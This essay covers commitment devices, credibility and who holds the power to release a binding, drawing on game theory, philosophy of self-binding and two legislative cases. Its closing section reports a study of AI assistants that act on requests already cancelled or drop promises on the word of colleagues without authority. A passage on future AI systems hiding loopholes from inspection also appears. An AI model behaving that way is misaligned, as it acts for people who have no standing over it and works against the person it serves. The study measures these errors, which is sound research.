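# Commitment devices and self-binding: when to trust a binding that can be undone

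## What a commitment is worth and how the power to undo it matters

A commitment device is an arrangement that removes one of an agent's future options, or makes it less attractive, so that the agent will follow a rule it would otherwise want to break when the time comes. Examples include a general burning the bridges behind his own troops and a teacher taking a nine-month salary in twelve instalments. Most of the theory comes from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, and some comes from economics and philosophy. It starts from the counterintuitive fact that an agent can gain by having fewer options, provided that someone else, or the agent's later self, has to act on the options that remain.

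The committer is the agent that binds itself, and the other party is whoever has to decide whether to rely on the binding. A commitment is credible when the other party has good reason to expect the committer to keep it. Irreversible commitments, such as burning the bridge you would retreat over, are the easy case, but most bindings can be undone somehow. A legislature can repeal its own law, and a man who locks away his cigarettes usually knows where the key is. *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (2005), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' account of that year's economics prize, gives the standard view that binding tactics work if the commitment is irreversible or can be undone only at a great loss. On this view, commitments that can be reversed with little loss win no large concessions. A small example shows exactly how large the loss must be.

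### The entry game

One firm, the incumbent, has a market to itself. Another firm, the entrant, decides whether to enter. If it does, the incumbent can accommodate it by sharing the market or fight it with a price war. The numbers below are payoffs, which measure how good each outcome is for each firm.

| What happens | Incumbent | Entrant |
|---|---|---|
| The entrant stays out | 10 | 0 |
| The entrant comes in, the incumbent accommodates | 4 | 4 |
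| The entrant comes in, the incumbent fights | 1 | −2 |

Economists have long studied games like this. Kreps and Wilson (1982) took the game in *Reputation and Imperfect Information* from the "chain-store game" of the German economist Reinhard Selten.

The usual way to solve such a game is backward induction. In *Game Theory*, Turocy and von Stengel (2003) describe this as finding the best move for the player who moves last, taking that move as given, and then working back through the earlier moves. Here the incumbent moves last. If the entrant enters, the incumbent gets 4 from accommodating and 1 from fighting, so it accommodates. The entrant can predict this, so it compares 4 from entering with 0 from staying out, and enters.

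Backward induction rules out an outcome that game theory's basic test, the Nash equilibrium, allows. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, defines a Nash equilibrium as a prediction of one strategy for each player, such that each player's strategy is the best one for that player given the strategies predicted for the others. A strategy is a complete plan, including what the player would do in situations that never arise. In one Nash equilibrium of the entry game, the entrant stays out and the incumbent plans to fight. Staying out is the entrant's best reply to that plan, and the incumbent loses nothing by planning to fight because it never has to do so. But if the entrant did come in, the incumbent would not fight. Game theorists therefore ask for a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is best for that player at every point of the game,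 including points that play never reaches. Rasmusen (2005), in *Dynamic Games with Symmetric Information*, a textbook chapter that covers the same game with different payoffs, rejects the "stay out, fight" pair because the incumbent's best reply to entry is to give way.

If the entrant did believe the incumbent would fight, it would stay out, because entry would bring it −2, and the incumbent would earn 10 without fighting. A believed commitment to fight is thus worth 6 to the incumbent, the difference between 10 and 4, and the incumbent should be willing to pay up to 6 for a device that secures the belief. This value has to be weighed against the temptation, which is what the committer would gain by breaking the rule when the time comes to keep it. Here the temptation is 3, the incumbent's gain from accommodating instead of fighting after entry.

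Confusing these two numbers leads to bad judgments about who deserves to be believed. The 6 is what the incumbent stands to gain from commitment before the entrant moves, and the 3 is its temptation to back out afterwards. If the monopoly were worth 100 instead of 10, the commitment would be worth 96, but the temptation would still be 3. Having more to gain from being believed doesn't make a committer more believable, though it does give it more reason to look for a device that works.

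A commitment can benefit the party that makes it and harm another, as when the incumbent's threat succeeds and the entrant loses 4. Other commitments help both sides. For example, a borrower's legal duty to repay makes a lender willing to lend. Credibility is calculated the same way for threats and promises.

### Why an announcement does not bind

The incumbent's easiest option is to announce that it will fight. Economists call this cheap talk, which Farrell (1987) describes in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry* as costless, nonbinding, nonverifiable communication. The announcement changes none of the payoffs in the table, so after entry the incumbent still prefers a payoff of 4 to a payoff of 1, and Rasmusen's entrant ignores the threat.

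Cheap talk is sometimes useful. Farrell studied firms deciding whether to enter a market with room for only one. Each would rather be the one that enters, but both lose if they enter together. Talk helps them sort out who goes in, though it cannot coordinate them completely if their interests conflict even a little. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, reject both the view that talk generally leads to efficient results and the view that it is never credible. Its value depends on whether the speaker's interests overlap with the listener's. Wolitzky's lecture notes, *Cheap Talk* (2024), give the case of a sender who always wants the receiver to take the same action, where no equilibrium has informative messages. The incumbent is in that position because it wants the entrant to stay out whether or not it would really fight. A bluffing incumbent and an earnest one would make the same announcement,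 so the entrant learns nothing from it.

A commitment has to change the game. Rasmusen recommends modelling it as an extra, earlier move in which the player chooses "commit to do X" before the other side acts. In practice this move is often an investment. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences mentions work by the economists Michael Spence and Avinash Dixit on firms that build an expensive plant with low running costs. Once the plant is built, the low running costs make high output, and so aggressive competition, the firm's best policy.

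The entry game shows how this can be worthwhile. Suppose the incumbent builds a plant that costs 2 whatever happens and improves its result in a price war by 4. Fighting now brings it 3 (the old 1, plus 4, minus 2) and accommodating brings it 2. The entrant knows the incumbent would fight, so it stays out. After paying for the plant, which it may never need at full capacity, the incumbent earns 8, or 4 more than it did without a commitment.

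### A binding that the committer can lift at will

Suppose the incumbent signs an undertaking to fight any entrant but can lift it at no cost and with immediate effect. This adds a move after entry, when the incumbent decides whether to lift the undertaking. If it keeps the undertaking, it must fight and earns 1. If it lifts the undertaking, it can accommodate the entrant and earn 4, so it chooses to lift it. The entrant foresees this and enters, and each firm earns 4, as if the incumbent had signed nothing. This is the game-theoretic version of Thomas Hobbes's seventeenth-century argument about rulers, that someone who can release himself whenever he likes is not bound.

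The result depends on both conditions, "at no cost" and "with immediate effect". If lifting the undertaking cost the incumbent more than 3, it would rather fight than pay, so the undertaking would bind it. Delay can have the same effect. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, imagines a house buyer who sends an agent with authority to pay up to $16,000, when the directors who gave the instruction cannot meet again for several months. The directors keep the right to change their minds but cannot use it before the sale is over, and if the seller knows this, the limit holds.

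### How reliable a binding has to be

Between a binding that always holds and one that never does lie the cases that people actually meet. Let the entrant think that the undertaking to fight will be gone by the time it matters with probability *q*. If it enters, it then expects 4 with probability *q* and −2 with probability 1 − *q*:

4*q* − 2(1 − *q*) = 6*q* − 2

This is greater than zero, the payoff from staying out, only if *q* is greater than 1/3. So the entrant stays out even if it expects the commitment to fail three times in ten. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences makes the same point about two countries in a territorial dispute, where one can deter the other from mobilizing its army just by committing to mobilize in response with a high enough probability.

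The threshold is the entrant's loss from a fight divided by the sum of that loss and its gain from accommodation, here 2/(2 + 4), or 1/3. With Rasmusen's payoffs, where the entrant gains 40 from accommodation and loses 10 in a fight, the threshold falls to 1/5. The more an entrant could win if the binding failed, the more reliable the binding has to be. The incumbent's payoffs do not appear in the formula, but they determine whether the incumbent would want to lift the undertaking, and so what value of *q* a sensible entrant should use.

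A binding that falls short of the threshold can be worse than none. If the entrant comes in and its estimate of *q* is accurate, the incumbent accommodates with probability *q* and otherwise has to fight. Its average payoff is then 4*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + 3*q*.

| Chance that the binding fails | Entrant's expected payoff from entering | Entrant's choice | Incumbent's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
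| 0 | −2 | stays out | 10 |
| 0.3 | −0.2 | stays out | 10 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | enters | 2.2 |
| 0.5 | 1 | enters | 2.5 |
| 1 | 4 | enters | 4 |

Between 0.3 and 0.4, the incumbent's payoff drops from 10 to 2.2, well below the 4 it would have had with no commitment. It has given up some freedom without gaining deterrence. Past that point, the incumbent does better with a weaker binding, because it less often has to fight a war after deterrence has failed.

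The entrant acts on its belief about *q*, and that belief may be wrong. If it doubts an unbreakable binding, it enters, and the incumbent must fight and gets 1. If it trusts a sham binding, it stays out and the incumbent gets 10. This gives an incumbent with a real binding good reason to prove it, and the entrant good reason to check whether the binding is a sham.

Such sharp thresholds arise because the entrant has only two choices. In bargaining, where the parties can divide the gains in any proportion, unreliable commitments have a more gradual effect. Tatur's *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments* studies negotiators who try to commit to a proposal before talks begin, with substantial uncertainty about whether the commitment will hold once they start. As both sides' commitment power shrinks towards zero, the outcome approaches the generalized Nash bargaining solution, a standard formula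 that divides the gains based on what each side would have without a deal and a weight for its bargaining strength.

### Three senses of "can undo"

How the entrant should estimate *q* depends on what it means for the committer to be able to undo the binding. This can mean at least three things, and a committer may be able to undo a binding in one sense but not in the others.

In one sense, a committer can undo a binding if the rules behind it give them the right to. A parliament can repeal a statute, and a company's board can withdraw an instruction. If using the right takes no money, effort or time, *q* is 1 whenever the committer is tempted, and the commitment is worthless. Often, though, the right belongs to somebody else, or to several people who must agree.

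In another sense, the committer can undo the binding but faces a penalty for doing so. A firm with no right to break a contract may still be able to break it and pay the damages. A politician can go back on a public promise and bear the embarrassment. The incumbent will undo the binding if the penalty is smaller than the temptation, which is 3. So *q* is the chance that the penalty is below 3, which is either 0 or 1 if the entrant knows the penalty. An entrant that thought any penalty from 0 to 12 equally likely would put that chance at 1/4 and stay out.

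Finally, the committer may be able to undo the binding by a means the other party does not know about. Schelling observed that any loopholes a threatening party leaves itself weaken the threat if the threatened party can see them. An invisible loophole leaves the entrant's estimate of *q* unchanged, so the incumbent gets the full deterrent effect and keeps its way out. Leskelä's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* raises this problem for future AI systems that might reveal their workings to one another to gain trust. Even a complete inspection would not easily rule out that a system had changed something in its surroundings beforehand. Once other parties suspect such tricks, they raise their estimates for everybody, which makes honest committers less credible too.

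The three senses require different evidence. Written rules usually determine whether the committer has the right to undo a binding, and the other party can read them. To judge what the committer would lose by undoing it, the other party needs to know something about what the committer values. A secret exit is the hardest to rule out, because one would expect to find nothing whether there is no exit or a well-hidden one.

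### Other people and one's later self

Two lines of thought about self-binding began at almost the same time in the mid-1950s, one about other people and the other about the committer's own future conduct. Thomas Schelling, an American economist, recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that he had his idea in graduate school while reading reviews of the founding book of game theory. He then saw it used during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations. His resulting 1956 essay describes tactics that rest on "some voluntary but irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice". Its best-known illustration is another house sale. A buyer would pay up to $20,000, and the seller knows it. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third person, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price now costs him more than $21,000 in all, which is more than the house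 is worth to him, so the seller can only take $16,000 or keep the house.

The buyer has changed his own incentives so that the seller will act differently. He likes the house as much as before and never expects to pay the forfeit. The incumbent is in the same situation, and this explains why Schelling insists that the other side must see and understand the commitment. Myerson traces Selten's and John Harsanyi's interest in this branch of game theory to Schelling's writings, and the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences credits Schelling's analysis of credible commitments with inspiring Selten's idea of subgame perfection.

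In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955), the economist Robert Strotz asked when someone who makes the best plan for the future will still want to follow it later, assuming nothing unexpected happens. His answer depends on how the person discounts, that is, how much less weight they give to events that are further off. If an event *t* periods away gets a weight of *k* to the power *t*, for some constant *k*, then each further period of delay reduces the weight by the same proportion, and the person will still want to follow the plan. With other patterns of discounting they generally will not, so they cannot rely on themselves to carry it out.

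Suppose someone gives full weight to today and half weight to every later day. A chore takes 6 units of effort on the day she does it and brings a benefit of 10 the day after. Today, she favours doing the chore tomorrow, because the weighted effort is 3 and the weighted benefit is 5. When tomorrow comes, the effort counts as 6 and the benefit still counts as 5, so she puts it off. Economists call this reversal dynamic inconsistency. Shefrin (2025) describes an everyday version, in which people put off until tomorrow what they could do today and keep procrastinating when tomorrow arrives. As in the entry game, we can calculate both the value of a binding and the temptation to escape it. Seen from today, a binding that made her do the chore would be worth 2 (5 minus 3), and tomorrow's temptation to escape it would be 1 (6 minus 5).

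Strotz saw two reasonable responses. One is to choose only plans that one's later self will carry out. The other is to precommit, either by removing the later choice or by arranging a penalty for misbehaving. His examples range from joining a Christmas savings club with poor returns to joining the army. He expected people to regret such steps later and try to get out of them, and wrote that "inability to default is the force of the precommitment." He thought precommitment would be more common if people were surer of their future tastes and opportunities. In *An Economic Theory of Self-Control*, Shefrin and Thaler (1978) complained that economists since Strotz had discussed inconsistency and precommitment without addressing the central problem, self-control, and offered a theory of it. Schelling later turned from bargaining to what he called self-management.

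A binding against one's later self doesn't have to convince a rival, so it can work even if nobody else knows about it. But the person who will try to escape it knows everything its maker knew, including how to undo it. A savings plan also has to hold every month to succeed, whereas a successful threat never has to be carried out.

In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song draws sailors to their deaths, so he has his crew tie him to the mast. Strotz took his epigraph from this episode, and the Norwegian philosopher Jon Elster made it the symbol of self-binding. In an earlier book, Elster had treated constitutions as a way for a society to bind itself. He largely withdrew the comparison in *Ulysses Unbound* (Elster, 2000), influenced by the historian Jens Arup Seip's remark that in politics people only ever try to bind others. Elster found this too stark but closer to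 the truth than his old view, and pointed out that Ulysses also put wax in the rowers' ears. An arrangement can thus restrain both its maker and other people, and anyone asked to rely on it should find out whom it restrains.

The crew could have untied Ulysses from the mast at any moment, and he knew he would beg them to. In his essay *Ulysses Unbound*, Pelc (2026) asks how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. In the passage that Strotz quotes, Ulysses has already told them to tie him tighter if he asks for release. The binding holds because he has no authority to call it off while the song lasts.

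## Who has the power to release the agent

Ulysses stays tied to the mast because his crew decides when to untie him. Thomas Hobbes thought a person could be bound only if someone else had the power to release him. In *Of Civil Laws*, a chapter of *Leviathan* (1651), he argued that a sovereign, whether one man or an assembly, is not subject to the laws of the state. The sovereign can repeal any law that troubles him, and Hobbes held that someone who can free himself whenever he likes is already free. He extended the argument to everyone, reasoning that because "he that can bind, can release", a person bound only to himself is not bound.

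If Hobbes was right, someone who wants their commitment to be trusted has to give another person the power to release them from it. Philosophers have mostly discussed his argument as a puzzle about duties to oneself, and they still disagree about it.

### Singer's paradox

The American philosopher Marcus Singer gave the puzzle its modern form in 1959. Muñoz, in *The Paradox of Duties to Oneself*, sets out Singer's three premises, which come to this:

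1. If A has a duty to B, then B has a right against A.
2. If B has a right against A, B can give it up and release A.
3. Nobody can release himself or herself from an obligation.

Singer argued that there are no duties to oneself. If Anna had a duty to herself to exercise, she would have a right against herself, and because she held the right, she could give it up and release herself from the duty. But nobody can release herself from an obligation, so Anna cannot have the duty. Singer likewise held that someone who says "I have promised myself to exercise" is only expressing a settled determination to do it, because a promise she could cancel at will would not be a promise.

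The argument does not apply to duties that concern oneself but are owed to someone else. If Anna promises a friend that she will exercise, the friend holds the right and only the friend can waive it.

Few people easily accept Singer's conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Obligations to Oneself* reports an objection from the philosopher Anita Allen, who asks why we should suppose that people who say they owe themselves something don't mean it literally. The entry adds that nobody speaks of having "rights against myself", even as a figure of speech. That is odd if Singer is right that talk of duties to oneself is metaphorical and that duties always come with rights.

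### Duties that cannot be waived

Most philosophers who defend duties to oneself deny that the person who has them can waive them. Followers of Immanuel Kant distinguish juridical duties, which concern outward acts and which others may enforce, from non-juridical duties, which also require the right motive. A creditor can cancel a debt, which is a juridical duty. The duty to care about your neighbours because they matter is non-juridical, and no one can cancel it, since your neighbours cannot choose to stop mattering. On this view, duties to oneself are also non-juridical, so no one can release the agent from them.

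Muñoz objects that this gives Singer most of what he wanted. Duties differ from good advice in that somebody may demand or enforce them, and nobody may enforce a non-juridical duty. Kantian duties also pose a difficulty for someone trying to make a commitment, because they arise from permanent facts about persons, such as their capacity for free choice, and a person cannot create a new one by deciding to follow a rule. Margaret Paton and Alison Hills, who defend such duties, accept that people cannot make binding promises to themselves.

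Another way to make a duty unwaivable is to ensure that the only person who could waive it is absent. In 1960 Daniel Kading gave the example of a promise to someone to do something after that person dies. The dead cannot release anyone, yet the promise seems to stand. Kading also described someone who has promised not to grant a release, and someone who has given the power of release to a third person. As Muñoz points out, these cases do little to rescue the traditional duties to oneself, because a person cannot outlive himself. They are more useful as designs for a commitment device, since they show that people can transfer the power of release by agreement.

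Paul Schofield tried to find a similar separation within one life. He argues that a person sees her actions from different perspectives at different times, each with its own interests. A middle-aged woman with lung disease, for example, could reasonably demand that her younger self stop smoking. The young smoker cannot waive that demand because she does not yet have the older woman's perspective.

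Muñoz replies that this proves too much. A patient who agrees today to have her wisdom teeth out next month imposes pain on a later self who has not consented, but surely she does nothing wrong. Schofield answers that his theory leaves open how much we owe our later selves. Schaab, in *Binding Oneself*, finds that answer unstable. If our later selves are like other people, we would expect the same strict limits on hurting them for a greater total good. Schaab also points out that present choices can affect which perspective a person later has. A writer who plays video games instead of working on a paper may regret missing the deadline, but if he had worked on the paper, he might have grown tired of it and stopped caring about the deadline.

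### Bound until released

Muñoz prefers to reject Singer's claim that nobody can release himself from an obligation. A student enrolled in a class must attend and take part until she signs a form to drop it, even though she could sign at any time. G. A. Cohen similarly replied to Hobbes in 1996 that a law covering the sovereign binds him until he repeals it, even though he could repeal it at any moment. A door can likewise be locked even if it would unlock as soon as anyone tried to go through it.

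To test whether Hobbes's principle might still be a truth of logic, Muñoz translates it into deontic logic, the formal study of obligation and permission. Writing ◊*p* for "*p* is permissible", the principle becomes

◊◊*p* → ◊*p*

Someone can be under an obligation and also have the power to end it. This would be a contradiction if being permitted to make an act permissible meant that the act was already permissible, but that principle is false. I may ask my neighbour Carol for permission to ride her bike, and if she gives it, I may ride it. It doesn't follow that I may take the bike without asking.

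Muñoz then raises a better objection and largely accepts it. Suppose the sovereign has forbidden littering but can change the law whenever he wants. He may have a reason not to break the law, but he can respect that reason by repealing the law before he litters. The law gives him a reason not to litter while it is in force, which is much weaker than a reason not to litter at all. Muñoz thinks duties to oneself work the same way when the person can easily waive them. They are real duties, but they give no reason to do what they require.

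Muñoz supports this by comparing them with promises to very accommodating people. Suppose you have promised a friend a lift from the airport and know she would gladly release you if you called. Your promise gives you a reason not to leave her stranded without calling, but no reason to drive rather than call. Muñoz derives this from a principle he calls Stability, which holds that the force of a reason against doing something cannot depend on your not doing it.

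Schaab rejects both the argument and the conclusion. The promise of a lift lapses only if the driver asks for release beforehand, not whenever he fails to turn up, so it doesn't depend on his compliance in the way that Stability forbids. And a duty that gave no reason to comply could not support blame. Schaab imagines a painter, Francis, who destroys his masterpiece because his contemptuous brother ridicules it, and afterwards blames himself. If deciding to destroy the painting also cancelled his duty to himself, Francis would have nothing to blame himself for.

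Schaab argues instead that releasing oneself is hard. He draws on Yuliya Kanygina, who requires a person to endorse the release on reflection, in line with her deeper commitments. By this standard, a leading scientist who injects himself with an experimental drug after careful thought has released himself from the duty to avoid self-harm, but a medical student who takes the same risk in a fit of bravado has not. In Schaab's own account, people owe some duties to themselves in a particular role. A philosopher who owes it to himself as a philosopher to finish a paper cannot waive the duty merely because he wants to play video games, since that wish does not belong to the role.

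Schaab supports the account with a series of cases. Schofield grants that a demand from one's future self can bind. Schaab asks us to suppose that the future self could release the person by travelling back in time or by telepathy. Neither change seems to make the duty less binding. Schaab then replaces the future self with another of the person's present roles, and sees no reason why that should matter either. The weakness for anyone relying on such a duty is that only the person who has it can tell which role he is acting in when he decides that he is released.

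### Being obliged and being predictable

Hobbes and his critics are arguing about whether someone is obliged, but the other party to a commitment wants to know whether the committer will comply. People may fail to do what they are obliged to do, and they may do what they have no obligation to do. For example, a borrower cannot forgive his own debt, but he may still fail to pay it. If an incumbent firm's new plant makes a price war profitable, an entrant can count on a price war even though the incumbent has no obligation to start one.

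In the entry game, the incumbent signed an undertaking to fight that it could lift at no cost. On Cohen's view the undertaking binds the incumbent until the incumbent lifts it, and on Hobbes's view it never binds. On either view, the entrant expects the incumbent to lift the undertaking after entry and then accommodate, which on Cohen's view breaks no obligation.

Who can release the committer affects the forecast if the committer has a conscience. Suppose the people who run the incumbent would lose 5 units to guilt and lost self-respect if they broke an undertaking still in force, but nothing if they lifted it properly. Their choices after entry are as follows.

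| What the incumbent does | Payoff if it holds the power of release | Payoff if an unwilling outsider holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Fights | 1 | 1 |
| Accommodates in breach of the undertaking | −1 | −1 |
| Lifts the undertaking, then accommodates | 4 | not available |

This scrupulous incumbent accommodates if it can release itself. If only an outsider can release it and the outsider refuses, the incumbent fights, and an entrant that knows this stays out. If guilt reduced its payoff by only 2 units, accommodating in breach would bring 2, more than the 1 from fighting, and the incumbent would accommodate in both cases. Giving someone else the power of release therefore makes a committer more predictable only if the committer's respect for an obligation still in force outweighs the temptation to break it. For anyone less scrupulous, the binding also needs a penalty or a physical obstacle.

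By the same reasoning, a promise to oneself works best where release would fail Kanygina's test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives her example of Linda, a diabetic who craves cake and asks herself what harm a piece or two could do. If Linda takes her promise seriously, she knows that this does not properly release her. Connie Rosati suggests that someone who makes such a promise puts her authority over herself at stake, which gives her an extra motive to keep it. But reflection would not restrain the incumbent, which still prefers 4 to 1 however calmly it considers the choice. Nor should reflection restrain someone who promised herself to save for a laptop and then got a pay rise that covers the price. Schaab thinks she should plainly be released. The toxin puzzle, a thought experiment about intending to do what one will later have no reason to do, concerns how far a settled intention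 can hold without any such backing.

### The Russian nobleman

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit described a man who tries to give up the power to release himself from a commitment. *Parfit and the Russians* (Beck, 1989) quotes the case in full. A young Russian with socialist ideals will inherit vast estates in several years and intends to give the land to the peasants. He knows that his ideals may fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away automatically, which he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He then asks her to promise to refuse if he ever changes his mind. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think that he has ceased to exist and regard the man who asks for her consent as only "his corrupted later self".

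The husband inherits, his ideals fade, and he asks his wife to consent to undoing the binding. Ordinarily, the person who receives a promise can waive it. The wife refuses because she thinks her husband cannot waive the promise she made to a young man who, in her view, no longer exists.

Parfit commends her refusal, and his theory of personal identity explains why. He held that a person's survival over time consists in psychological connections, such as memories, intentions and character traits, and that these connections vary in strength. When they become weak enough, we can speak of a new self. On this view, the young Russian is like a dead man to whom a promise was made, and his wife is in the same position as the promisor in Kading's example.

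Beck objects that the theory also raises problems for the young man's plan and his wife's promise. If a promise made by one self cannot commit another, it is hard to see how the young man could give away land that his later self would inherit. And if some twenty years have turned him into a new self, they have probably done the same to his wife, in which case she never made the promise she thinks she is keeping. If the change is only partial, she is still bound to some degree, but he also keeps some of his right to release her, since there was more to the young man she made the promise to than his socialism. Beck admits that he cannot say how her remaining obligation and her husband's remaining right would balance.

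Schofield's theory creates another difficulty for the young Russian. It explains why a person cannot now waive a duty owed to their later self, but it also allows that binding that later self can wrong them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the Russian as an example of this wrong.

The two bindings in this case differ in who can release them. The document binds the husband, and he and his wife can revoke it together at any time. The promise binds the wife, and on Parfit's view nobody living can release her from it. But she keeps her legal power to consent, so if she signs, the revocation is valid even if it betrays the young man she made the promise to.

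The peasants stand to lose if the binding is undone, but they have no power of release. They depend on the wife continuing to treat her husband's request as a stranger's, and on her resisting a man she lives with and whose wealth she may share. A third party may give way if the committer can persuade or pay them, and the young Russian chose one with her own reasons to do so. A document he could revoke only with the peasants' agreement would have needed no theory of personal identity, and it would have protected them much better, because agreeing would mean giving up the land themselves.

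### Two laws that their makers could repeal

An assembly consists of parties that need one another's votes, so one party may be able to stop the rest from repealing a law. Hobbes instead wrote of an assembly as if it were one person, able to free itself from its laws when it pleased.

The Conservatives and the Liberal Democrats formed a coalition government in Britain in 2010. A prime minister could then ask the monarch to dissolve Parliament and call an election at any time, so the Conservative prime minister could have dropped his partners as soon as the polls looked good. According to *Liberal Democrats in coalition* (2016), both parties also wanted to protect the government against no-confidence motions that might destabilise it. The constitutional scholar Vernon Bogdanor told the House of Lords Constitution Committee (2010) that fixed terms had been in the Liberal Democrats' election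 manifesto, and that the idea then entered the coalition agreement merely as an understanding that both partners would have to agree before dissolving the coalition.

The coalition's programme first proposed that a vote of 55% of the House of Commons could trigger an early election. This meant 358 of the 650 seats. The Conservatives held 306 and the Liberal Democrats 57, so together they had enough votes, with 363. The Conservatives could not reach the threshold alone, and neither could all the other parties combined, which held 344 seats including those of the Liberal Democrats. After criticism in Parliament, the government raised the threshold to two-thirds of all seats, or 434.

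The resulting Fixed-term Parliaments Act 2011 set elections five years apart. The official notes to the Act, the Cabinet Office's *Fixed-term Parliaments Act 2011*, describe two routes to an earlier election. Two-thirds of MPs could vote for one, or the Commons could pass a motion of no confidence and then fail to express confidence in any government within 14 days. The Act also abolished the monarch's power to dissolve Parliament.

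None of this applied to repeal, which needed only a simple majority. Before the Act passed, Hazell (2010) warned in *Fixed Term Parliaments* that it would be very difficult to entrench and would create a norm rather than a rigid rule. He mentioned that giving the House of Lords an absolute veto over any amendment could strengthen it, but Parliament did not do this. He also pointed to Canada, whose government ignored its own fixed-term law in 2008, a year after it passed.

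Between 2010 and 2015 the Conservatives did not have enough votes to repeal the Fixed-term Parliaments Act by themselves. They needed support from either the Liberal Democrats, who had the most to lose from repeal, or the Labour opposition. This gave the Liberal Democrats real protection, but not a veto. The next general election took place on the date set by the Act, 7 May 2015. It is hard to say how much of that was due to the Act, and Hazell had argued that an effective coalition would survive whatever the law required.

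By 2019 the coalition had ended, and Boris Johnson, now prime minister, wanted an early election. Many MPs feared that he would use a dissolution to take Britain out of the European Union without an agreement. UK Parliament's *MPs vote against motion for an early general election* reports that on 4 September the Commons voted 298 to 56 for an election, 136 votes short of the required 434. Two further attempts under the Act also failed. The government then introduced a short bill that set the 2011 rules aside and named 12 December as election day. According to the Institute for Government's *Fixed-term Parliaments Act 2011*, such a bill needed only a simple majority in the Commons, although the Lords also had to pass it.

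The bill went through all its Commons stages on 29 October. UK Parliament's *MPs have voted for a early parliamentary general election* (2019) gives the final vote as 438 to 20, and the bill became law two days later. That many supporters would also have met the two-thirds rule. The bill let the Commons decide the election date, which under the 2011 Act was set on the prime minister's recommendation. MPs voted 315 to 295 against moving the election to 9 December.

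A simple majority of the Commons always had the power of release, so the two-thirds rule in the Fixed-term Parliaments Act lasted only until a majority wanted to set it aside. While the Liberal Democrats were in government, the prime minister needed their votes to form that majority. By 2019 the Liberal Democrats, who had wanted the protection, no longer had the votes to keep it in place. Two years later the Commons passed a bill to repeal the Act.

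Depositors had much less control over a law that Argentina's Congress passed in August 2001, during a banking crisis. Law 25,466 declared bank deposits "intangible", or untouchable, and barred the state from postponing their repayment, changing their currency or exchanging them for government bonds. It also described depositors' claims as property rights under the constitution, which gave depositors an argument to use in court. But Congress could suspend the law without asking them, and the government that had to keep the promise was running out of money.

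Depositors could still withdraw their savings, and at the end of November they did, in another run on the banks. On 1 December the government limited cash withdrawals to 250 pesos a week. In January 2002 an emergency statute suspended the deposits law, and in February a presidential decree converted dollar deposits into pesos at 1.40 pesos to the dollar. Savers had many other reasons for alarm and might have left even faster without the law, so the run does not prove that it was worthless. Still, within about six months the state had done what the law forbade, and the people it was meant to protect had no vote on the suspension.

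On paper, the two laws were equally reversible because both legislatures kept the right to repeal, but repeal depended on different people's agreement. A Liberal Democrat in 2011 could see from the seats in the Commons that repeal would probably need his own party's consent, whereas an Argentine saver had no similar grounds to expect that repeal would need savers' consent.

### Who may release an AI agent's promise

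Written rules about release help only if the agent follows them when somebody tells it to stop. In *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested this with AI assistants in a simulated workplace chat. A team member asks the assistant to do something once a condition is met, such as booking a room when the agenda is final, and the assistant promises to do it. Later somebody cancels the request, and the researchers observe what the assistant does when the condition is met.

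Alice is the creditor, the person to whom the assistant owes the action. She can release the assistant from this promise, a power Wei and colleagues call standing. Anyone she names to decide for her also has standing, as does anyone the operator's policy authorises. Outranking Alice does not by itself give her manager standing. If a colleague reports that Alice has cancelled, the assistant should ask Alice, and if someone claims that the room is closed, it should check. Once Alice has cancelled, a colleague without standing cannot revive the promise.

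The researchers combined 15 pairings of speaker and message with two operator policies, a short or long wait, eight kinds of task and three wordings, for a total of 1,440 episodes. One policy stated who could cancel a request, and the other didn't. The researchers used two kinds of task to tune the set-up and reported results on the other 1,080 episodes. Because they measured two opposite errors, an assistant couldn't appear to have good judgment just by following a simple habit. For example, an assistant that never drops a promise would avoid one error but make the other every time.

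| Model | Drops a promise nobody cancelled | Acts after the creditor's own direct cancellation | Drops the promise, without asking the creditor, on the word of someone without standing | Same error when the policy states who may cancel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 8% | 69% | 18% | 13% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 8% | 39% | 19% | 5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64% | 39% | 61% | 56% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 31% | 0% | 64% | 21% |
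| gpt-6-luna | 36% | 8% | 58% | 24% |
| gpt-6.1-sol | 17% | 0% | 28% | 1% |

Every column except the last is for the silent policy. The figures for dropped promises include some forgetting, and Llama dropped promises about as often when nobody had cancelled them. One task left out the text the assistant was supposed to post, so some models asked for it instead of acting.

The two Qwen models failed in opposite ways. The smaller one typically acknowledged Alice's cancellation, then carried out the task anyway a few turns later. The larger one kept track of her cancellation but let almost anyone else cancel too, although the power of release was formally Alice's. It dropped the promise in 89% of runs after a direct cancellation by a colleague of equal rank and in 97% after one by the manager. The figures for gpt-6.1-sol were 83% and 100%.

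Colleagues could also undo a release. Under the silent policy, when Alice cancelled and a colleague then told the assistant to go ahead after all, five of the six models acted on the colleague's word in 67% to 100% of runs. The sixth, gpt-6.1-sol, did so in 8%.

Wei and colleagues then gave the models different pieces of missing information to see which errors each piece would correct. Telling the models that a promise belongs to the person who received it cut unauthorised release by gpt-6.1-sol from 28% to 7%, but did little to stop the smaller models from acting on cancelled promises. A note recording who each promise was owed to reduced unauthorised release further in most models, but made three of them more likely to act after a valid cancellation, apparently because the note still listed the promise as open. Gemma's rate of acting after such a cancellation, whether by Alice or someone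 she had named, rose from 53% to 74%. It fell to 32% when the note also recorded the release.

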